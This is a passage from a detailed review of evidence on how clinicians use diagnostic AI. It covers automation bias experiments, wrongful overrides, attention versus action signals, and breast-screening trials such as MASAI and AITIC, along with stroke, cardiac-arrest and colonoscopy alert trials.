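Schlicker and colleagues found that only 12.5% of the physicians said without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. The physicians' confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI, and physicians who blame themselves for a run of difficult cases have no reason to report a fault in the system.

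### Forming a view first

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is *cognitive forcing*, which makes clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by randomly assigning physicians either to classify the sound first or to see the AI's answer immediately. In the group that answered first, accuracy still fell as the AI became less reliable. In the final block, according to Neely, this group's accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer immediately.

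The experiment undermines the idea that an initial answer reliably protects a clinician from a bad AI, but that gap does not show that forming a view first is harmful. The experiment tested a single diagnostic skill in only 48 physicians, 38% of whom were still in training. In the final block, the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so a first impression may have been a poor one to hold on to.

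The safety net in the German screening study also has the radiologist judge first, but it triggered an alert in only a small share of readings, while the heart-sound physicians saw an AI answer for every recording. Clinicians might think harder about a rare alert, or they might defer to it more, and the heart-sound experiment can't show which.

Training clinicians is the other common proposal. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians who had been taught how AI works and where it fails were still misled by wrong advice from a language model.

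### Errors the AI did not cause

When a doctor and an AI give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied the AI or may have made the same mistake independently because the case was misleading. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know how often doctors make that mistake without seeing the AI's answer.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment designed to test whether doctors catch an AI's errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with language models playing patients with hard-to-diagnose illnesses. In 140 consultations chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it also produced diagnoses, but the doctor never saw them.

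The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the match rate was 17 percentage points higher when doctors could see the suggestion, with an uncertainty range from 3 points lower to 37 points higher. This difference was not statistically significant (P = .09).

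More than half of the doctors' first diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion, but most of those matches might have happened without it. In a hard case, the same misleading symptoms can lead a doctor and an AI to the same wrong answer, which is the overlap problem that Amin and colleagues modelled. The Dratsch comparison of right with wrong suggestions can't separate the AI's influence from this overlap, because it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

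Cusacovich and colleagues also report counts that can be used to compare the effects of correct and incorrect AI suggestions, though they don't emphasise this comparison. When the AI was right, doctors who saw its suggestion matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%), and doctors who didn't see it matched it in 47 of 73 (64%). Displaying the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that the doctors could tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

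Even so, the doctors did better with the AI overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of assisted consultations, compared with 65% of unassisted ones. An AI that is right more often than it is wrong can raise average accuracy even if its users accept bad advice as readily as good advice.

Several things limit the result. The unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, which favored the AI. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and one author lists the company that makes the tool as an affiliation. In the easiest quarter of cases, the assisted doctors did about 8 points worse than the unassisted doctors, but the researchers defined easy cases as those on which the unassisted doctors had scored well. Some of those scores will have been luck, so any second group would tend to score lower.

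### Learning from patients who recover

Clinicians might make up for being misled at first if they learn from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments on this, with 105 and 118 people who said they were practising physicians.

Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

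In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but 56% of the others, so they withheld the drug from many people who would have benefited. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. They gave it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

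In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. The correct rating was now 0, but they rated the drug 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

Physicians failed to learn partly because of how they used the labels. A doctor who treats 89% of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive leaves only about three untreated, which is too few to show how often such patients recover on their own. By following the AI's classification, she misses the evidence that would show it is wrong.

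It is less clear whether this was a mistake in clinical reasoning. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification system may be sensible in that position. They also accept that doctors in practice have patient histories and medical knowledge to weigh against a label. Their stronger point concerns the effectiveness ratings, because a physician could reasonably follow the labels while treating patients and still give the useless drug a low rating after seeing 60 outcomes. Neither experiment included a group with labels from a human expert, so the effect may apply to any authoritative label. An earlier study by the same researchers found similar behaviour in members of the public.

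### The best case for override

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) got a far more encouraging result in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They set up a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight physicians each saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and set the doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerous.

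The researchers asked each physician whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, and physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion, since the recommendation would most likely have been stopped in those cases too.

These physicians reviewed the AI's doses under favorable conditions. They had no time limit and could examine the mannequin, read the handover note and check the chart with its blood results. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could see at once how far the AI's differed. The researchers had told them that the system had worked on past data but had never been tested on new patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, such as a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high.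 The researchers acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped.

A radiologist looking at a plausible but wrong category on a mammogram has few of these advantages, which could explain much of the difference between the 83% here and the results of Dratsch and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered most, but it is unlikely to have been the AI's explanations of its advice. Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but not more at the explanations on it. They didn't go back to the chart or monitor more often either. The simplest reading is that they only needed to notice a large gap between the AI's dose and their own.

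The physicians, who were in charge of the decisions, also turned to colleagues. They asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after seeing unsafe advice, up from 40% before seeing any advice. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones. The nurse, following a script, tried three times to change each physician's decision about one unsafe recommendation, and succeeded with only two of the 38, both juniors.

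However, physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The abstract compares this figure with the 92%, but only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion. Without those requests, the figures are 83% and 29%.

In the experiment a third of the advice was unsafe, so stopping 29% of the safe advice was a modest drawback. If an AI gave unsafe advice 5% of the time, the same physicians would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every thousand, along with about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those 275 stops would do no harm, because doctors disagree widely about these doses and the physician's own choice might be just as good. But if the AI's doses were better than the physician's, which is the only reason to install such a system, patients would lose that benefit more than a quarter of the time.

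### Rejecting correct advice

Wrongful overrides are easier to count when a case has one right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 100 eardrum photographs to three professors and ten trainee specialists at a Korean hospital. Each diagnosed every image without AI and then, three months later, with an AI that was right on 95 of the 100.

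The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians later accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right only 31.7% of the time. Junior trainees did worst, and were right in 8 of their 48 rejections. Professors were right in 11 of 26.

Despite the 31.7%, the clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, though not well enough given how accurate the AI was. The AI was wrong on five images, which makes 65 readings across 13 clinicians, so at most 65 of the 499 disagreements involved an AI error. A clinician who rejected the AI at random would have been right at most 13% of the time, and the clinicians did at least twice as well as that.

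Across the 1,300 readings, clinicians made 467 errors without AI and 129 with it. The AI alone would have made 65. Clinicians therefore did much better with the AI than without it, but still made about twice as many errors as the AI would have made alone.

The study probably makes the AI look better than it is. Two specialists labelled all the training and test images, and the researchers dropped every image on which the two disagreed. The AI was therefore tested against the judgement of the same people it had learned from, while a professor with a slightly different idea of what an inflamed eardrum looks like would be marked wrong. The test set also contained no completely healthy ears. Because everyone read the images unaided first, some of their improvement may have come from practice or from three more months of training.

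A second experiment had a firmer standard of truth, because pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue samples. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists from four countries judge 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can turn into cancer, both with and without AI. In 16% of decisions, the endoscopists ended up with a wrong diagnosis although the AI had given the right one. Only 11 of these 165 errors came from endoscopists who abandoned a correct first answer, and the rest came from endoscopists who stuck with a mistaken one. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI beyond a sense that it "did not feel right".

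The counts in these three papers are detailed enough to estimate both of the numbers that the override models need:

| Experiment | AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that clinicians caught | Correct outputs that clinicians overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care doses, Festor and colleagues | 33% | 83% | 29% (safe, not necessarily best) |
| Barrett's oesophagus videos, Roser and colleagues | 15% | 36% | 19% |
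| Eardrum images, Yi and colleagues | 5% | 51% to 58% | about 8% |

Only the intensive-care physicians met the previous section's condition for improving on the AI alone, and their AI gave dangerous advice a third of the time. In the Barrett's experiment, endoscopists made 324 errors in 1,034 decisions without AI and 264 with it, while the AI alone made 154.

Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. That figure leaves out 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. Subtracting those gives a net gain of 110 decisions, or about 11%. The gain is still large, and it is uncomfortable for defenders of override because it would come from removing the clinician's judgement altogether.

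The two kinds of error also call for opposite remedies. Warning clinicians that the AI can fail should help them catch more of its errors, but it may also lead them to reject more of its correct advice. Encouraging them to trust the AI may lead them to miss more of its errors. A hospital can't choose sensibly between these remedies without knowing how often its own AI is wrong, and results from an experiment that measures only automation bias will always seem to support more scepticism.

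### Attention signals and action signals

All of these experiments gave clinicians an answer to accept or reject. An AI could instead tell them only that a case needs extra attention. A chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, with about 300 players, compared the two approaches. An *action signal* recommends a move, while an *attention signal* marks the position as critical and leaves the player to find the move. In a hospital, an action signal might be "recall this woman", and an attention signal might be "look at this mammogram again".

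Action signals are easy to use because the player receives the best move and can simply play it. But a move that a much stronger player would choose can lead to a position that the recipient doesn't understand and would never have reached alone, and she must then play on without help. Attention signals avoid this problem because the player follows her own plan. A doctor in intensive care could face a similar problem if she accepted an unusual combination of drugs from an AI and then had to manage the consequences overnight.

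Attention signals depend more on the user's expertise. Telling a strong player that a position is critical may be enough for her to find the right move, while a weaker player may think for longer and still miss it. If the same holds in medicine, a prompt to look again would help an experienced radiologist more than it would help a trainee. The trainees in the ear study gained most from an AI that gave them the diagnosis. This fits the idea, but Yi and colleagues didn't test attention signals.

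An attention signal resembles triage because it changes how much effort a case receives but leaves the judgement to the clinician. It gives her no answer to copy or wrongly override, but as with any alert, its absence can still mislead her.

Chess is nonetheless weak evidence about medicine. Everything relevant is on the board, and a computer can identify the critical positions with near certainty. In screening, most flagged women turn out to be healthy, so clinicians may learn to ignore the flags. A chess player also sees the results of a bad move within minutes, whereas an interval cancer can take two years to appear. Action signals cause later harm in chess because each move sets up the next one. Treating sepsis hour by hour is similar, but reading mammograms is not, because one woman's result has no effect on the next image. None of the clinical experiments above compared the two kinds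 of signal directly.

### What simulated tasks cannot show

The most serious gap in these experiments is that they don't test how well clinicians catch rare errors when disease is also rare. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the Dratsch experiment were wrong, while the software's "normal" tag in the German screening study was wrong for only about one woman in 7,700. A radiologist who read 100 tagged mammograms a day would see such an error about once in 15 working weeks. People may well become less likely to notice something they almost never find, in which case radiologists would catch a smaller share of errors in screening than in the laboratory. But a wrong suggestion might instead stand out more after thousands of correct ones, and an experiment with 40 images can't show which of these happens.

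Real stakes could also change the results in either direction. Participants know that researchers are watching and may suspect a trick, which should make them more careful than usual, but knowing that no patient will suffer should make them less careful. In the ear study, clinicians had a minute per image but took a median of three seconds. Festor and colleagues' physicians could take as long as they liked, but they had no other patients to worry about, and the researchers say their simulation couldn't reproduce the competing demands of a real ward.

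The experiments also could not test the effects of long familiarity with a tool. The intensive-care physicians saw six recommendations each, and the endoscopists in the Barrett's experiment rated their previous experience of AI-assisted work at about 2 out of 5. After a year with the same system, a clinician might know that it struggles with certain scars or scanners and reject its advice in just those cases, or she might have stopped checking. Her own skills may change too. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% after. Other things may have changed over the same period, but no one-hour experiment could have detected such a decline.

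Neely proposes measuring catch rates outside the laboratory by planting known errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases and counting how many she finds. A screening programme could add old mammograms with confirmed cancers to a radiologist's daily list, give them falsely low AI scores, and see which ones she recalls. This would test clinicians who know the tool well and believe the patients are real. The planted cases would take up reading time, though, and the programme would have to keep them rare, or radiologists would soon start looking for them.

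## Trials of AI triage and AI alerts in live care

Trials in live care test AI under real working conditions, and researchers can follow patients over time to find out who had been ill. But a trial usually compares whole workflows, so it can show that one found more cancers or led to earlier treatment without showing how often clinicians caught the AI's errors.

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

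### How MASAI worked

Women at four sites in southwest Sweden had their mammograms as usual, and the image archive then randomly assigned each set of images to the AI group or the control group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists knew which group the images were in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not. Before each reading session, the radiologist rolled a die and read images from the control group on a roll of 1 to 3, or from the AI group on a roll of 4 to 6.

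In the control group, the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, and the AI never analysed the images.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the image monitor. If the program had marked suspicious areas, they read the images first without the marks and then with them. An extra flag identified women in the top 1% of risk, whom radiologists were to recall by default. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a doubtful case to a consensus meeting.

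An early safety analysis included 39,996 women in the AI group. Apart from 306 whose images the program failed to score, they divided as follows:

| AI score | Women | Readers | Marks available? | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 examinations.

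Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in a control group of almost the same size. They made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345, compared with 83,231). The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. In both groups, 1.5% of the women screened were recalled but did not have cancer. The researchers did this analysis to decide whether the trial could safely continue. They could have halted it if detection in the AI group had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1.

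Sánchez also reports that, in the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (uncertainty range 1.09 to 1.51). The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Nobody measured the hours saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction in readings in the safety analysis would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour.

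The safety analysis also shows that radiologists often overrode a strong recommendation from the AI. The program flagged 490 examinations as being in the top 1% of risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women by default. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301. Recalling all 490 would have raised total recalls in the AI group from 861 to 1,162, so the radiologists' right to refuse spared many women further tests. Some of the 301 may have had cancer, but the safety analysis was done too early to show how many.

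### Interval cancers and the 12% figure

MASAI was mainly designed to test whether using only one reader for most women would lead to more missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, hence the widely reported "12% fewer interval cancers".

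The uncertainty range for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is below 1.2, the limit set by the trial's 20% margin, so the AI-supported method passed the test for non-inferiority.

The trial didn't establish a 12% reduction, because the same range shows that the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, including no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed in about 41% of such trials.

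The trial also passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the range past 1.2. At these rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

Coverage of the trial often left this uncertainty out. Lund University's announcement gave the 12% reduction without a range, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited AI with the reduction. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went further, reporting that AI had improved outcomes for patients with breast cancer. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, quotes the 12% but adds that it was not statistically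 significant.

The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), fewer large ones (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). These are encouraging signs, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

### Why sensitivity rose more clearly

Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was significantly higher in the AI group (80.5%) than in the control group (73.8%; p = 0.031), even though the number of missed cancers hardly differed. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

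Sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it misses as many as before. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening in the AI group and about 260 in the control group. Adding the interval cancers gives about 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening.

Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but after two years doctors had diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. AI probably brought forward the diagnosis of some of these extra cancers, which would otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is *overdiagnosis*, which exposes women to treatment they don't need. Both kinds count as successes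 in the sensitivity figure.

Lång and colleagues raised this concern in the safety analysis. With AI, the number of in situ cancers found, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose from 38 to 60, while the number of invasive cancers rose from 165 to 184. But Lund University says that most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. That makes early detection a more likely explanation for much of the gain. Later screening rounds would test this better, because finding cancers earlier should leave fewer to find in those rounds.

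### Triage, marks or both

MASAI changed several things at once. Most women had one reader instead of two, radiologists knew the AI's score, marks drew their attention to particular areas, and the highest-risk women had a default recommendation for recall. Comparison with the control group, which had none of these changes, can show their combined effect but not how much each contributed.

The reduction in workload came from triage, because showing radiologists the AI's marks does not remove any readings. The rise in detection is harder to explain by triage. No woman in the AI group had more readers than she would have had in the control group, and removing a reader cannot by itself increase detection. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Something else must therefore have made up for the lost readings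 and raised detection above the control group's level.

The marks, which are the part of the design that clinicians can override, may have helped, and so may the sorting. Among women with a score of 10, one in 14 had cancer, so radiologists had good reason to look closely at each of those examinations. The researchers designed the trial to make use of the bias that AI introduces. They expected that radiologists who knew the scores would recall high-risk women more readily and low-risk women less readily.

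They saw no sign that this bias did harm, because the false positive rate stayed the same. However, that rate would only show whether radiologists recalled too many healthy women. A radiologist falsely reassured by a low score would clear a woman with cancer, and the mistake would appear later as an interval cancer. The final interval cancer results are somewhat reassuring, but they combine women with low scores, who may have done worse under the new system, with women with high scores, who may have done better.

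Separating the effects would take a trial with four groups:

- double reading without AI
- double reading with marks
- triage without marks
- triage with marks

MASAI compared only the first and the last, with scores and a recall instruction added to the last.

### AITIC and the cancers nobody would have read

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested rule-out, the form of triage in which nobody reads the low-risk cases. It compared rule-out with ordinary double reading in 31,301 women (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

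It was a *paired* trial, meaning the researchers applied both methods to every woman's images. In the standard method, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI method, Transpara first scored them, and any examination with a score of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no further reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 19,917 examinations counted as normal on the AI score alone, which left 11,384 for radiologists. The AI method required 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%.

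The pairing also made the trial ethically easier to run. Two radiologists still read every examination under the standard method, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Their readings also let the researchers check for cancers in the examinations that the AI had closed. If the standard readers found a cancer in an examination with a score of 5, the researchers knew that the AI method would have missed it.

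There were 11 such cancers. Together, the two methods found 252, which the figures from OncoDaily divide up like this:

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Both methods found it | 174 |
| Only standard reading found it, and the AI had closed the examination | 11 |
| Only standard reading found it, and radiologists using AI had cleared it | 13 |
| Only the AI method found it | 54 |

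The standard method therefore found 198 cancers and the AI method 228, an increase of 15.2%. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. This leaves out the 13 that radiologists cleared while using AI. The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI method.

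Unlike MASAI's results, these numbers also make it possible to separate the effect of closing cases from the effect of AI support. Closing the low-risk examinations lost 11 of the 198 cancers (5.6%) that standard reading found. Among the examinations that radiologists still read, the AI method found 54 extra cancers and missed 13, a net gain of 41. Some of those differences would have occurred without AI, since two pairs of radiologists do not agree on every image. But the overall result depended on the support given to radiologists as well as on the triage. The trial's margin for detection was a relative loss of 5%, which closing cases without AI support would have exceeded on these counts.

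The AI missed cancers in some women and helped to find them in others. A programme that adopted the method could expect to find more cancers overall, but some women whose tumours two radiologists would have caught would get a letter saying their result was normal. ScreenPoint Medical notes that in ten of the 11 closed cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, which suggests the signs were subtle. However, the purpose of a second reader is to catch cancers that the other misses.

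The 11 are only the cancers that standard double reading found, so there may be others among the closed examinations. A cancer that both standard readers missed would stay hidden until it caused symptoms or showed up at a later screening. It wouldn't count against the AI method in a comparison with double reading, because both methods missed it, but it would matter to anyone telling a woman how reliable a score of 5 is.

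For the same reason, the trial could not compare interval cancers. A cancer that only one method detects is still diagnosed, so it can't later be counted as an interval cancer for the other method.

### More recalls in Córdoba

The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% with the AI method, a relative increase of 14.8% (uncertainty range 9.0% to 20.6%). Even the lower end of that range was above the 5% increase that the trial's margin allowed. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, reported that recall had met the test for non-inferiority, but according to the paper's abstract, it did not.

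The AI method would have recalled about 220 more women and found cancer in 30 more. That is about one extra cancer for every seven extra recalls, about the same yield as in ordinary reading. Some programmes would accept that trade-off, though about 190 more women would have further tests for a cancer they don't have.

The rules in Córdoba may have contributed to the increase in recalls. According to an earlier study of the programme, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, a woman there is recalled for further tests if either reader requests it, with no consensus meeting to reconsider doubtful cases. If AI support makes each reader slightly more suspicious, every extra suspicion therefore leads to a recall. In MASAI, radiologists could take doubtful cases to a meeting, and recalls barely rose.

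The results also differed by type of scan. About 17,000 women had ordinary digital mammograms, and about 14,000 had *tomosynthesis*, which builds up an image of the breast in thin layers. For ordinary mammograms, the AI method found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. For tomosynthesis, both measures stayed about the same.

Of the 11 cancers in examinations that the AI had closed, nine were in tomosynthesis examinations and two were in ordinary mammograms. Judging by the published reductions in workload, the AI closed about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms. That is one known cancer in about 1,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one in about 5,400 closed mammograms. The figure for ordinary mammograms is close to MASAI's, where single readers found one cancer for every 5,000 women with scores of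 1 to 7 on the same version of the program. Two cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis should be wary of relying on the average for the whole trial.

ScreenPoint Medical itself says that neither its US clearance nor its European certification covers using the program to close examinations without a radiologist.

### AI as one of the readers

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, used AI as a third reader instead of having it sort cases. Two radiologists and a program made by Lunit read each mammogram. Lehnen and colleagues explain that the radiologists could not see the program's result. If the program's score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion even if both radiologists had called it normal. Sossavi and colleagues report that the researchers took the threshold from a separate set of images instead of adjusting it to the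 women in the trial.

Every mammogram had three independent readings, so the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (range 1.00 to 1.09), while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (range 0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists.

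Hiding the AI's result kept it from influencing the radiologists' first readings, so automation bias could only enter at the consensus stage. This makes it easier to credit the AI with the cancers it found. But the radiologists knew that a colleague would read the same images, so the trial can't show whether a radiologist would read differently as the only human reader, perhaps with more care, or with less because she trusted the program to catch what she missed. The same uncertainty applies to AITIC. MASAI is stronger on this point because its single readers had no second human reader.

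AI-STREAM, a Korean study, tested AI that radiologists could override in a screening programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. So AI can raise detection in live screening without triage. It saved no readings because the programme already used the minimum of one per mammogram.

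Triage can also direct extra care to some patients. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial for women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but had an AI score in the top 6.9%. Researchers randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months, but the paper covers the earlier question of how many cancers the scans find. Because the women in both groups had high scores, the trial tests whether an MRI helps the women the AI selects, but not whether another way of choosing them would work as well.

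### Alerts during a procedure

Outside breast screening, some of the best trials of AI that prompts a doctor to look again are in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI analyses the video and points out possible *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. This is an override design because the doctor decides whether each one is real.

Sánchez reviews two randomised trials. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the figures were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

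These results are much better than one might expect from the laboratory experiments on override. One likely reason is that a doctor can quickly check the AI's prompt by moving the camera closer, so a false alarm often takes her only a few seconds. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram has no such easy way to check it. However, the colonoscopy gains were mostly in detecting small growths, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

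Sánchez also describes a trial in which an AI diagnosed diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking its answers. Among 900 people with diabetes, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. These results met the targets agreed with the FDA, but the trial measured only the program's accuracy. Whether such a program helps patients also depends on the care they would otherwise receive. Missing about 13% of cases is a serious failing if a specialist would have examined the patients promptly, but less serious if nobody would have examined them.

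### Urgent care

Triage in urgent care is usually meant to save time. Sánchez's review includes a randomised trial of stroke software in four specialist centres. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe this kind of trial in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. The software checked brain scans for a blocked major artery and sent alerts to the stroke team's phones. The four hospitals, all in the Houston area, switched it on one after another in random order, so that each could be compared with itself before the switch and with the hospitals still waiting.

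Among 243 patients who had the clot removed, the time from arriving at hospital to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes (uncertainty range about 4 to 18). The alert prioritised cases by getting clinicians to look at the scan sooner, and did not require anyone to change a diagnosis. The saving was less than a third of the 36 minutes in the queueing example by Thompson and colleagues, although their figure was for a particular workload and counted only the wait for a reading. If their assumption about the value of earlier treatment is right, saving 11 minutes would leave about 3% of patients with less disability, a benefit too small for a trial of 243 people to detect reliably.

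An earlier Danish trial tested an alert that was meant to make people reconsider. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software flagged a call, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The software flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests.

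Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The high rate without the alert left little room to improve. About seven in eight alerts were false alarms, which gave dispatchers a good reason to trust their own judgement. The software alone had been more sensitive than dispatchers working without it, but most of that advantage did not carry over to the dispatchers who saw its alerts.

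The two trials differed in patients, software and outcomes, so they can't show that changing the order of work succeeds where changing people's decisions fails. The colonoscopy trials are a clear counterexample to that claim. The two trials do suggest that an alert helps only where there is room for improvement, since stroke teams had minutes to save and the Danish dispatchers already missed few arrests without one.

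### What the trials leave out

MASAI and AITIC tested the same version of the same AI program. In MASAI, all the mammograms came from one make of X-ray machine, and 16 radiologists at a single unit read them. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone, so a screening programme with less experienced staff might not get the same results. The researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the AI worked equally well across racial or ethnic groups.

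Developers release new versions of AI software before trials of the old ones finish. In a study of past mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of an AI model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. If a programme using MASAI's rules made this upgrade, two readers would see more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the interval cancers, which radiologists tend to miss.

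Two years of follow-up is long enough to count interval cancers, but not to measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It may also be too short to show how radiologists' use of AI changes. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead people to rely too much on AI over time, and a trial that ends after one screening round would miss most of that change.

None of these trials randomly assigned patients to triage or override using the same AI. AITIC comes closest to separating the two. De Vries and colleagues tested one model in several workflows, but all the women in their study had the same standard reading. A direct comparison would assign one group of women to two readers who both see the AI's marks, and another group to one or two readers, depending on the AI's score. A trial that measured interval cancers would probably have to be larger than MASAI, which had more than 100,000 women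 and would have failed its statistical test if there had been a few more interval cancers.

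## What deployed systems show

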